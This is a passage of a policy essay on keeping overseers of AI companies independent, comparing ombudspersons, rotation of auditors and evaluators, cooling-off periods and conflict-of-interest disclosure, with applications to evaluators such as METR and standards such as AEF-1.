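The University of California's declaration of best practices for its ombuds offices lists limits on their authority, including limits on conducting formal investigations, advocating for one party and adjudicating disputes. These limits follow largely from the promise of confidentiality. A company should tell a manager the evidence against them before punishing them, and that evidence will often reveal who supplied it. An ombudsperson who could punish people would therefore have to choose between treating the accused fairly and protecting the source. Managers would also become as guarded with the ombudsperson as with an investigator.

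An ombudsperson can't, however, demand the test records, delay the release or reverse a dismissal. If the chief executive listens but does nothing, the ombudsperson can raise the matter again or resign. Of the three conditions for effective challenge, the role is strongest on incentive, but the ombudsperson's influence depends on who is willing to listen.

Employees can also lose legal protection by telling only an ombudsperson about a problem. The University of California's ombuds cannot receive notice on the university's behalf, so telling them may not count as telling the employer. California's protection for safety staff who report dangers may also not apply if the person they told has no power to investigate or correct the problem. A good ombudsperson would warn the engineer about this at the first meeting.

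### Newspaper ombudsmen and their contracts

Newspaper ombudsmen investigated readers' complaints and drew their influence from publishing their conclusions, often in the newspaper they were criticising. They needed protection from editors more than secrecy, and a fixed contract gave some of them that protection.

The Washington Post appointed its first ombudsman in 1970. Charles Seib held the post from 1974 to 1979. His son recalled in Poynter (2013) that Seib signed on for five years and was the only employee whose contract guaranteed his independence. Later ombudsmen had two-year contracts. An editor couldn't easily dismiss an ombudsman over a column, but the newspaper didn't have to appoint another when the contract ended.

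The Washington Post abolished its ombudsman position when Patrick Pexton's contract expired on 28 February 2013, and replaced him with a "reader representative" who was an ordinary employee. According to iMediaEthics' *Wash Post's New Readers Rep?*, the representative would report to Fred Hiatt, the editor of the editorial page. Hiatt said that money was not the only reason and that "the media world has changed". Pexton had predicted the decision in a column quoted in TheWrap's *Washington Post Eliminates Ombudsman Position*, attributing it to cost-cutting, new technology and a financially weaker newspaper's greater sensitivity to criticism. The New York Times ended its equivalent position, the public editor, in 2017. Its publisher argued that readers on social media had become a more vigilant watchdog than one person could be.

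Online critics can spot a misleading headline, but they can't walk over to a reporter's desk and ask what happened.

Hiatt had promised that the new representative, Doug Feaver, would be "totally independent in his judgment". Media Matters' *Washington Post Reader Representative Departs, Replacement Unclear* (2014) found that 26 of Feaver's 28 blog posts over about nine months only collected readers' comments. This shows how little criticism the newspaper got from the arrangement it chose. But it doesn't show that losing the contract made Feaver timid, because his job description had changed along with his contract, and Media Matters is a liberal pressure group.

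A fixed term protects the current ombudsperson, but protecting their successor requires a commitment to keep the position. Outside evaluators whose contracts last a few weeks or months also lack lasting protection.

### An ombudsman who challenged intelligence leaders

US intelligence analysts face the pressure Kent described, because they must work closely with policymakers without telling them what they want to hear. A 2004 law therefore requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, to appoint someone to advise analysts and, where appropriate, open inquiries into biased or politicised reporting. Barry Zulauf held this job from 2018 to 2021.

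In 2020, analysts studying foreign threats to the US election complained to their managers that politics was distorting their work. Almost all of them were unsuccessful, according to Zulauf (2021) in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*. The analysts then went to their agencies' ombudspersons, three of whom went to Zulauf. He interviewed analysts, managers and senior officials, and granted anonymity to those who asked for it.

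The ombudsman's report, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sent to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 6 January 2021 (ODNI, 2021), concluded that there had been "politicization from above and below". The acting director, Richard Grenell, had delayed a report on election threats for weeks, and it underwent apparently politically motivated editing. Some China analysts seemed reluctant to put their work forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies. CIA managers had also pressed officials on loan from the CIA to withdraw their support for a memo offering an alternative view of China's activities. Those officials had a reason to give in because they would eventually return to the CIA, but the memo still came out.

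Reviewers who checked the published intelligence reports against the usual standards found no lack of objectivity. Zulauf's evidence came from emails and from people who described how officials had delayed and edited the drafts. An overseer who read only the finished reports would have missed this evidence.

Zulauf and his deputy then told John Ratcliffe, the director at the time, that they believed he and other leaders had broken the law. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to dismiss him. By Zulauf's account, Ratcliffe instead made sure the report went out unchanged. According to ODNI's report, he also accepted its recommendations, including better training and a ban on intimidating dissenters. But Ratcliffe didn't accept the analysts' view of China. The Washington Times (2021) reported that he accused them, in a document dated 7 January, of playing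 down China's role in the election.

The inquiry ended two months after the election, too late to correct what policymakers had read beforehand. Zulauf did not interview Grenell, who had left the office, and never found anyone who admitted writing the talking points that he considered the most egregious attempt at politicisation.

He also had more power than the International Ombuds Association's standards provide for, because he could open an inquiry and find that leaders had broken the rules. People came to him in confidence, but his influence came from a law, 35 years of experience and a Senate committee that was waiting for an answer. His independence still depended partly on his willingness to lose his job, because the director he was accusing had authority over him.

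### What the evidence on effectiveness shows

One successful inquiry can't show how well ombudspersons usually work, and research provides only limited evidence. A 2016 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on their procedures, used surveys, interviews and case studies to describe the benefits of federal ombuds offices, but it wasn't an experiment comparing similar agencies with and without one. In *Carman*, the appeals court noted that McDonnell Douglas had offered no evidence that its ombudsman settled disputes better than other methods did.

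The way ombudspersons work makes such evidence hard to collect. Researchers can't easily follow up cases from an office that destroys its notes, and a problem solved in an informal conversation leaves little record. A rise in visitors is also ambiguous, because it could mean that staff trust the office more or that the company has more problems. The Ombuds Effectiveness Project, described in the International Ombuds Association's *Resources for Practicing Ombuds*, has been gathering examples of how ombuds report to their organisations. These examples could improve ombuds' reports, but they won't show whether leaders act on those reports.

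An AI company could learn more by running an anonymous survey, like Boeing's, both before and after it appoints an ombudsperson. The survey could ask whether staff know where to take a safety concern.

### What AI companies have in 2026

No leading AI company has publicly reported having an organisational ombudsperson. In surveys for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026), companies could tick "Ombudsperson" in a list of people to whom staff can report concerns. None of the companies that answered the question ticked it. Some skipped the question, so one of those could have an unreported ombudsperson.

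The 2026 index may give readers the opposite impression, because it awards Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta full marks for an "Ombudsperson Channel", which it defines as a reporting channel run by an outside whistleblowing service. That definition describes a hotline, which passes reports to the company, rather than an ombudsperson, who helps someone decide whether to make a report.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report anonymously through an Integrity Line, which the company's Compliance team manages. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance may then take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Staff can also go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI.

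The Compliance channel is useful, and Compliance can exchange messages with people without learning who they are. But Compliance also investigates misconduct, which under the policy includes unauthorised disclosure to third parties. A researcher unsure how much to tell METR, particularly after the October dismissals, would have to ask a team that might later investigate the disclosure. An ombudsperson could discuss the question without opening a case.

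Anthropic's reporting channel covers violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, noted that the first published version was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under an internal policy. In February 2026, the company added a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations, according to the update log for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). This comes closest to an ombudsperson's work, though it covers only one policy and Anthropic hasn't described it as a neutral office.

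In April, Anthropic also promised regular briefings to the trust that chooses some of its directors, and let the trustees request outside reviews of its risk reports. The trustees will know more, but briefings from the company don't give engineers a private way to reach them.

Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a process for confidential or anonymous reports about catastrophic risks. Every report would ultimately go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee may be questioning a decision that the Chief AI Officer made.

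California Legislature's *SB 53* now requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal process for reporting a good-faith belief that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee every month and give its officers and directors summaries every quarter. Contractors are not covered because legislators removed them from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

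Illinois passed similar requirements in July 2026 and also lets staff use the attorney general's workplace hotline, while New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Connecticut will require anonymous channels from January 2027.

The quarterly summaries partly fill the role of an ombudsperson, because directors learn about patterns of complaints from them even when executives would rather they didn't. But the company writes the summaries, so it can describe a worrying pattern as a few unrelated complaints.

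| Channel | Who hears the concern | Is it an ombudsperson? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | The Compliance team | No; Compliance also investigates staff |
| Anthropic's reports of policy violations | People the company designates | No; it is a formal reporting channel |
| Anthropic's informal inquiries | People the company designates | No, but it is similarly informal |
| Meta's planned process | A governance group and two senior managers | No; they help run the work in question |
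| A direct line to directors | People who can overrule executives | No; directors make decisions and aren't neutral |
| Briefings for Anthropic's trustees | Trustees, who hear from the company | No; staff can't use them to raise a concern |
| The process SB 53 requires | Whoever the company chooses | No; it handles formal disclosures |

An AI company could add an ombudsperson without replacing any of these. The person would need a fixed term, a budget that executives couldn't cut and regular private meetings with outside directors. To reassure its staff, the company could also promise to keep the position for several years, which the Washington Post never did in its contracts.

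## Rotating overseers on a schedule

A fixed term stops a company from dismissing its ombudsperson early. It can also force out an overseer when both the overseer and the company want the arrangement to continue. *Rotation* means replacing an overseer after a set period, regardless of performance, so a company can't use it to get rid of a strict overseer, and an overseer can't delay it by being lenient.

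### What a successor brings and what the old overseer takes away

Suppose an evaluator has worked at an AI company for three years and trusts the engineer who runs the safety tests. The engineer has always used the right model version, so the evaluator has stopped checking. A successor might compare the version numbers in the first week because they are still learning what the records contain.

An evaluator who knows that a successor will soon reread the files has a reason to fix weak conclusions now. The successor also has no earlier mistakes to cover up, unlike the auditor in Moore and colleagues' four-year example.

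Rotation can reduce the money at stake too. *Auditor tenure and rotation* (Lennox, 2014) gives the example of an auditor who earns $10 a year from a client. Upsetting the client could cost the auditor $100 if they expect to keep it for ten years, but only $50 if a rule will end the relationship in five.

Rotation works only if the whole organisation has to leave. When METR replaces one of its staff at Anthropic with another, the newcomer has no old friends there, but METR still hopes to keep the work, so it has just as much to lose by offending the company. Rotating the organisation ends that hope as well as the personal relationships.

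The main drawback is lost knowledge. A new overseer doesn't know which documents are worth reading or who will answer an awkward question, and nobody there has a reason to trust them yet. Lennox adds that people who must leave soon have less reason to learn things useful only at their current client. They may become "lame ducks" in their final year, or their employer may move its best staff to clients it can keep for longer.

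### The limits on auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Section 203 requires US audit firms to replace the partner who leads a listed company's audit, and the partner who reviews it, after at most five years in a row. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then required both partners to stay away from that client for five years, which, as FindLaw explains, went further than the Act. An SEC answer reproduced by PwC (2003) sets looser limits for other partners on the audit.

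The international ethics code for accountants lets a partner stay on the same client's audit for up to seven years. The *Long Association Close Off Document* from IESBA, the board that writes the code, counts these years cumulatively across the main partner roles, so a partner can't stay longer by switching from leading the audit to reviewing it. The European Union also allows seven years, but member states can set a shorter limit, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*.

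| Rule | Who must leave | Longest service | Break before returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law and SEC rules | Lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| US law and SEC rules | Other audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| International ethics code | Partner in charge of the audit | 7 years | 5 years |
| European Union | Key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |

A short break barely interrupts the relationship. The international code used to require only a two-year break, so a partner could serve the same client for 14 years out of 16, according to IESBA's *Long Association with Audit Client Limited Re exposure*. IESBA's *Stakeholder Questionnaire* reports that the break for the partner in charge was raised to five years in January 2017.

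*Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* reports that partners who returned to former clients after a mandatory break tended to treat them more favourably than other partners did. Partners were also more likely to return to clients whose accounts had needed larger corrections just before the break ended, and a client with a strict new auditor may well want the old one back.

All of these limits apply to individuals, who can hand the client to a colleague at the same firm. The EU also limits audit firms to ten years with a client, which countries can extend to 20 if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if more than one firm does the audit (FM magazine, *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU*, 2014). The US audit regulator asked for comments on a similar rule in 2011 but never adopted one.

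Several countries have tried requiring companies to rotate audit firms and given up. Spain set a nine-year limit in 1988 and dropped it in 1995, two years before it would have forced any firm out. South Korea's rule took effect in 2006 and lasted until 2009. Singapore suspended its rule for local banks during the 2008 financial crisis because changing auditors would be expensive, and had not restored it by 2012. Lennox found the official reasons unpersuasive. Singapore, for instance, never explained why audit quality would matter less in a crisis.

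### New auditors and bad accounts

*Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared clients of the six largest audit firms, matched by industry and size. Companies that had kept the same firm for only two or three years had worse financial reports than those that had kept it for four to eight. Reports were no worse after nine years or more.

A link between new auditors and bad accounts may not count against rotation, even though rotation would replace experienced auditors with new ones. A company that wants to manipulate its accounts may dismiss an auditor who objects, and an auditor who distrusts a company may resign. Companies with bad accounts would then usually have new auditors, even if new auditors did excellent work. Lennox considers this explanation hard to rule out in any study of voluntary auditor changes.

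A study summarised by the International Federation of Accountants assessed audits directly, using reviews that scored 55 parts of the work. Quality was lowest in the first year. In audits of private companies, it soon improved but fell again once the auditor had been with the company for a long time. In audits of public companies, it never fell. Investors, analysts and regulators also watch public companies, which may make up for an auditor who has become too comfortable. If that is the reason, AI developers are probably more like private companies, because few outsiders can check their safety work.

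### When a rule forces the change

Studies of compulsory auditor changes avoid much of the problem with causation because auditors leave on a fixed schedule. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses unusual data from China, where audit firms must tell the finance ministry what profit each listed client reported before the audit. If the published profit is different, the auditor made the company correct something.

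These corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. A change of partner shouldn't affect how many mistakes a company makes before the auditor arrives, so the extra corrections probably came from better auditing. Departing partners seem to have looked harder for mistakes before a colleague could see their work, and their successors seem to have still found some they had missed.

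The effect is much smaller among US audit partners. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US auditors. The data cover 17,903 yearly audits of 3,333 companies between 2008 and 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner. The paper compares the quality of audits of the same company at different points in a partner's term, using several measures, such as later corrections to the accounts and faults found by inspectors.

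On average, audit quality did not decline over an audit partner's five-year term. The test on accruals, the accounting entries that leave room for managers' judgement, could have detected a change as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year. There was also little sign that new partners noticed more problems. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to earlier accounts in the first two years after a change, possibly because the new partner had spotted old mistakes.

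To get this result, new audit partners worked extra hours in their first year, although the fee usually fell. At large, complicated clients, they also seem to have "shadowed" the departing partner before taking over. The firms therefore paid for much of the handover themselves, which a small nonprofit evaluator might struggle to afford.

Gipper and colleagues could compare a partner's fifth year only with the four before it, so their results can't show what would happen if partners stayed for 15 years. They suggest the five-year limit may be short enough to prevent a decline, in which case the rule could be working well even though they found no benefit from each change.

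### The last three years in Italy

For decades, Italy has required companies to change audit firms periodically. A company appoints a firm for three years and can renew the appointment twice, after which the firm has to leave. The firm can hope for another term only during its first six years.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, expected auditors to be stricter in their final term, when they could no longer win reappointment. They found that auditors did become more conservative then, judging by the accruals they accepted and how promptly the accounts recognised losses. Investors' reactions to earnings also suggested more confidence in the figures.

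The auditors also knew the company best by then, which could explain the improvement too. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found lower-quality accounts in the first three years after a change of firm than in later years, and concluded that the Italian evidence did not support compulsory rotation. The two studies partly describe the same pattern, and both explanations could be right. But an audit firm should have learned most of what it needs within six years, so a later improvement fits better with the firm no longer hoping for renewal, or knowing that a rival will soon read its work.

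Who picks the successor also matters. In Gujarat, the three-year limit didn't keep auditors honest, because each plant could replace one lenient auditor with another.

It isn't clear that rotating firms adds much to rotating people. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2021), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, studied a system that required both and found that the benefits seemed to come from changing the partner. They did not call firm rotation useless, because a new partner might be stricter only when the firm also has to leave eventually.

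### An experiment with bribes

Rotation looks much more effective against deliberate exchanges of favours. In the late 1990s the German government planned to rotate officials in posts open to corruption, and *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) tested the idea in a laboratory. An earlier version, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), gives the details.

Most of the participants were students in Bonn. Half played firms and half played officials, although the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds:

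1. The firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers.
2. If the official accepted, the official received three times the amount. There was also a 0.3% chance that both players would be thrown out and lose everything they had earned.
3. The official chose between two decisions. The honest one gave each of them 36 talers. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

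An official who accepted a bribe of 4 talers but still made the honest decision earned 48 talers in that round, compared with 42 for helping the firm. The extra 6 talers are tempting if the official and the firm will probably not meet again. If they will, the official might do better by helping the firm and collecting another bribe next time.

When the same pairs stayed together, firms offered 2.93 talers on average and officials made the harmful decision 43.3% of the time. When the computer formed new pairs at random in every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and the rate of harmful decisions fell to 14.3%. Officials also seemed less likely to reciprocate offers of similar size.

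In later experiments, rotation also generally made officials less corrupt, but it didn't always reduce bribe offers. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials from both countries reciprocated bribes less often when paired with strangers. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, rotation didn't reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

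No real organisation could replace its officials after every decision. Abbink also left out the cost of training people for new jobs, so the experiment can't show whether rotation is worth it. We can also learn little from it about an overseer who is honest but too trusting. A new evaluator might become biased as quickly as the agents in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiments did.

### Why the findings differ

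Much of the disagreement probably arises because some studies look at changes of audit partner and others at changes of audit firm. When a partner leaves, most of the files and many of the colleagues who know the client stay, but when a firm leaves, nearly all of that goes too. This may explain why a change of partner in China brought more corrections, while a change of firm in Italy was followed by worse accounts.

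A rotation rule can also have a different effect from the handovers it requires. Lennox describes a study by Harris and Whisenant in which financial reporting improved in Brazil and South Korea after those countries required companies to rotate audit firms. When the researchers added Italy, they found that reporting was worse in the years just before and after each change. Auditors may have done better work overall because their time was limited, but worse work around each handover.

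Some studies may also have misdated changes of partner. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found that a change of partner brought difficulties that could last for years at smaller audit firms. US firms did not publish partners' names then, so the researchers assumed that each partner stayed for five years. Gipper and colleagues later found that 38% of changes within a firm came earlier, and that unexplained early changes were more common when the accounts had needed correcting or inspectors had found faults. Mixing those cases with routine changes could make rotation look better or worse than it is.

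### How long an AI overseer should stay

If a new evaluator needs six months to learn how an AI company works, that takes up 10% of a five-year term but 33% of an eighteen-month one. Shorter terms also require more people. The table shows how many people it would take to keep six posts filled for five years if nobody returned.

| Length of term | Share of the term spent learning | People needed for six posts |
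|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 33% | 20 |
| 3 years | 17% | 10 |
| 5 years | 10% | 6 |

METR has six people at Anthropic and only 25 technical staff in total, so eighteen-month terms would eventually use up most of them at a single company. When their terms ended, METR could move people from Anthropic to OpenAI, where some of what they had learned would still be useful. But both companies worry about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals, and moving people directly between them would add to that worry.

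The table probably overstates how much is lost while new evaluators learn the job. They do some useful work in their first six months, and that is also when they are most likely to question what everyone else takes for granted. AI systems change within months, so much of what an experienced evaluator knows about a particular model goes out of date anyway. Knowledge of which engineer to ask, or which records are incomplete, stays useful for longer.

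Five years, or the seven that the US nuclear regulator allows its inspectors at one plant, would be a long time at an AI company, which may release many models in that period. Rotation works better when trust builds slowly, and even an eighteen-month limit may not stop an evaluator from adopting the company's outlook. One New York Fed employee told Beim that capture had set in within three weeks.

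The terms that METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire have announced don't appear to limit how many years one person may spend evaluating the same company. For now, short stays are the more pressing problem. If learning the job takes six months, Transluce's six-week team and Apollo's four-month team at OpenAI will leave before they have learned it. Like Italian auditors in their first two terms, they may also hope for another contract, so they have the disadvantages of rotation without its main protection.

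A single long, non-renewable term would suit evaluators better. A three-year term, for example, would give an evaluator two and a half years of informed work and no reason to please the company in the hope of staying. The evaluator's organisation would still have that reason unless the limit also applied to it. But so few organisations are qualified that forcing METR out of Anthropic altogether might leave no capable replacement, so it seems wiser to rotate the people first.

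Rotation is riskier for a company's own safety staff. If managers decide who moves and when, they can use rotation to remove someone who objects. Like the CIA officials on loan in Zulauf's inquiry, a researcher who expects to return to a product team next year also has a reason not to upset its leaders.

### Staggered teams and second reviewers

An evaluator can keep more of its knowledge by replacing people a few at a time. EU law requires senior audit staff to rotate gradually, as individuals rather than as a whole team. CPA Australia's *Auditor independence and rotation* suggests overlapping terms, so that the lead auditor and the reviewer don't leave at the same time.

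In a team of six with three-year terms, two people could leave each year. Each newcomer would still spend six months learning, so the total time lost would be the same as if everyone left together. But at least four experienced people would always be there to help the newcomers and to notice if the company tried to take advantage of them.

Those four could also pass on the old team's assumptions. Gipper and colleagues found that clients were more likely to correct their accounts when a new lead partner arrived together with a new reviewing partner or senior manager, which suggests that replacing more of the team at once uncovers more errors. The companies weren't chosen at random, so their problems may have prompted the larger change. Still, an evaluator that staggers its team's rotation should probably ask newcomers to write down what looks odd before their colleagues explain it.

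Adding a second reviewer provides some of the benefit of rotation without replacing the first. ICAEW's *Rotation of audit partners and staff*, guidance from a British accountancy body, lists an additional independent review as another way to address long relationships. State and federal examiners who take turns at US banks provide a similar check, because each can see what the other let pass.

Reviewing also takes much less time than doing the work. In Gipper and colleagues' data, the typical reviewing partner spent 51 hours on an audit, compared with 293 for the lead partner. METR could try this at Anthropic by having a colleague who has never worked there spend a few days reviewing the embedded team's evidence before each report. Anthropic would have to let the reviewer see the confidential material. The reviewer would also need to read some of the original records, because the embedded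 team's summary could leave out whatever the team had stopped noticing.

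## Cooling-off periods, recusal and disclosure

Rotation rules set when an overseer leaves but don't restrict where they work next. An evaluator who has spent three years inside an AI company knows its models, staff and weak points, and few employers would pay more for that knowledge than the company itself. An evaluator who expects a job offer from the company may soften their reports long before receiving it.

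A *cooling-off period* is a set time that must pass before someone may move between an overseer and the organisation it oversees. *Recusal* means standing aside from a case because of a personal or financial tie to it. *Disclosure* means telling readers about the tie, and is the mildest remedy because the person keeps working. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests cooling-off periods where the hope of a future job could influence an overseer, and disclosure for ties that other safeguards miss.

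### Two predictions about an overseer's next job

An overseer who hopes to work for a company might go easy on it to win its goodwill. The overseer might instead be strict, because companies want people who know the rules and can find problems, and strictness can show both. For example, an evaluator who uncovers a hidden flaw in an AI model would look like a good recruit for the developer's own safety team.

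Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal tested both predictions in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015). They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined private firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been stricter than their colleagues, judging by measures such as the damages collected and whether the case named the chief executive. But there was some evidence of leniency in a group based in Washington, DC.

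The study covers only cases that the SEC took to court. It would miss a lawyer who talked colleagues out of bringing a case, which may be the easiest way to do a future employer a favour. Law firms may also hire lawyers who were already tough, in which case the hope of a job didn't make them tough.

In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit rating agency analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and focused on those who left to join a company they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings of the future employer with another agency's ratings of the same company. Before the move, the analysts' ratings became inflated relative to the other agency's. The researchers found no sign that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other companies, so the inflation wasn't simply a result of general leniency.

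Market prices didn't support the higher ratings, which became less informative about the companies' ability to repay. This makes it less likely that analysts rated the companies highly and wanted to work there because they had learned something good about them.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many examiners later join law firms that file applications, and they granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them but didn't, so studying only actual job moves will miss part of the effect. Later patents also cited the resulting patents less, which suggests they were of lower quality.

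These findings differ partly because strictness improves an official's job prospects only when future employers can see it. An SEC lawyer who wins a case does so in public, often against the kind of firm that might hire them. Few people notice whether a patent examiner was strict about one application among thousands, but the firm that filed it benefits directly if it is approved.

An AI evaluator is probably closer to the credit analyst than to the lawyer. The company that might hire the evaluator is also the subject of the report and would usually prefer a mild one, and redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge the evaluator's work. The company's own safety researchers can judge it, though, and they may have a say in hiring. The prospect of an industry job also doesn't always lead to leniency. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that such prospects explained why state bank examiners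 were more lenient than federal ones.

### One-year limits for auditors and bank examiners

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an audit firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another top accounting officer worked for the firm on the company's audit during the preceding year. Auditors may still take these jobs, but a company that hires one too early has to find a new audit firm, which gives it a reason to wait.

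The limit on bank examiners followed a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington, which held accounts for foreign embassies and for Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. In July 2004 a Senate subcommittee published an investigation of the bank's weak controls against money laundering. According to its report, the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs had advised his superiors against formal action in 2001 and kept papers about the Pinochet accounts out of the agency's electronic files. He retired in 2002 and became an executive at Riggs. The subcommittee thought he had come to act more like the bank's advocate than its regulator. Riggs pleaded guilty in 2005 to failing to report suspicious transactions.

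Under a law Congress passed in December 2004, a senior examiner who had lead responsibility for a bank for at least two months of their final year can't accept pay from that bank, or from the company that controls it, for one year after leaving. They can still join a rival bank the next day. An examiner who breaks the rule risks a fine of up to $250,000 and a ban of up to five years from the banking industry.

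Most of what the subcommittee criticised happened while the man was still an examiner, so a wait would have helped only by making the job at Riggs less tempting. Suppose an AI company would pay an evaluator $200,000 a year more than a nonprofit does, and the evaluator would work at the company for four years, earning an extra $800,000. If a one-year wait shortens that to three years, the extra pay is still $600,000, and most of the temptation remains. If there is also only a 50% chance that the offer will still be open after the wait, the expected gain falls to $300,000.

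The second case may be more realistic in AI than in banking, because a company that needs someone now may not hold the post for a year. A cooling-off period also stops a former overseer from negotiating with recent colleagues.

Copying these rules for AI evaluators would be awkward. California, where many of the companies and evaluators are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking another job. METR therefore probably couldn't enforce a promise by its staff not to join Anthropic for a year, and a cooling-off period might have to be set by law. A rule modelled on Section 206 could let Anthropic get rid of METR with a single attractive job offer, if METR had to stop assessing the company whenever it hired one of METR's evaluators. Audit clients can do this too, but the public loses little when they do, because another large audit firm can take over.

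A long ban could also discourage good people from becoming evaluators, particularly if it covered every leading AI company. Evaluators would find it easier to accept a one-year ban on joining the company they had assessed, during which their own organisation paid them to do other work.

### METR's policy and the AEF-1 standard

METR commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing any that remain in its reports. Under its policy, METR should decide what needs attention by listing every potential conflict among the people working on an assessment, along with what each person contributed, and asking whether a reasonable outsider who read all of this would trust the assessment materially less.

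The test is demanding because it covers ties that no list would anticipate. It also considers what people did, so a conflict matters less in someone who fixed the software than in someone who wrote the conclusions. But METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, people badly underestimated how much their role had affected their judgement, so METR could apply the test sincerely and still be too easy on itself. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, so that an actual outsider would judge them.

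The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators. METR used it for the *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce used it for an evaluation of how models behave around mental health. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (3 December 2026), Bak-Coleman looked for gaps in the standard. People involved in the project had pointed him to the standard after his first post, which was about the forum's ties to the industry. The table lists the clauses on independence and the gaps he identified.

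| Part of AEF-1 | What it requires | Gap, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The company being evaluated has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | A competitor could have such control |
| 2.3 | The evaluator publishes and follows a conflict-of-interest policy | None identified |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | The checklist's specific questions miss many of them |
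| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses equity stakes, including a competitor's | It has to disclose the stake but can go ahead |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether staff on the project also work for the company or its direct competitors | Past jobs, past consulting and job offers |
| Family shareholdings | The standard addresses shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependent | Other relatives, friends and colleagues |

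Bak-Coleman also complained that the standard cites almost nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest outside AI and runs to about 19 pages, though medical journals manage with a policy of about a page.

He claimed only that no "specific prompt" in the checklist would catch certain conflicts, and for most of them that seems right. The general duty in 2.4 would still cover a job offer or a sister's shares if the evaluator considered them relevant. But an evaluator inclined to overlook an awkward tie can answer every specific question truthfully and never consider the general duty.

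The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called the AEF-1 standard one example of what the field needs and said that far more work was necessary. The letter also asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the leading AI companies, an added condition that would exclude some evaluators altogether.

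Requirement 2.3 leaves each evaluator to write its own rules, which differ a good deal. Under Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, staff must report potential conflicts, and anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependent, must not take part in evaluating its systems. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) similarly recuses people with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Apollo charges its clients a market price, but it refuses pay that depends on the result and doesn't accept grants or investments from them. Anthropic also holds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. All of these rules are much clearer about financial interests than about jobs and friendships.

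### Recent jobs and job offers

According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators on METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures that METR published with the assessment. In the AEF-1 checklist, METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

The answer was literally correct, because talks aren't employment. METR also told readers about the talks, although the checklist didn't require it. The case therefore shows a gap in the standard, but no attempt by METR to hide anything. There is no evidence that the talks changed the findings, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic the same day.

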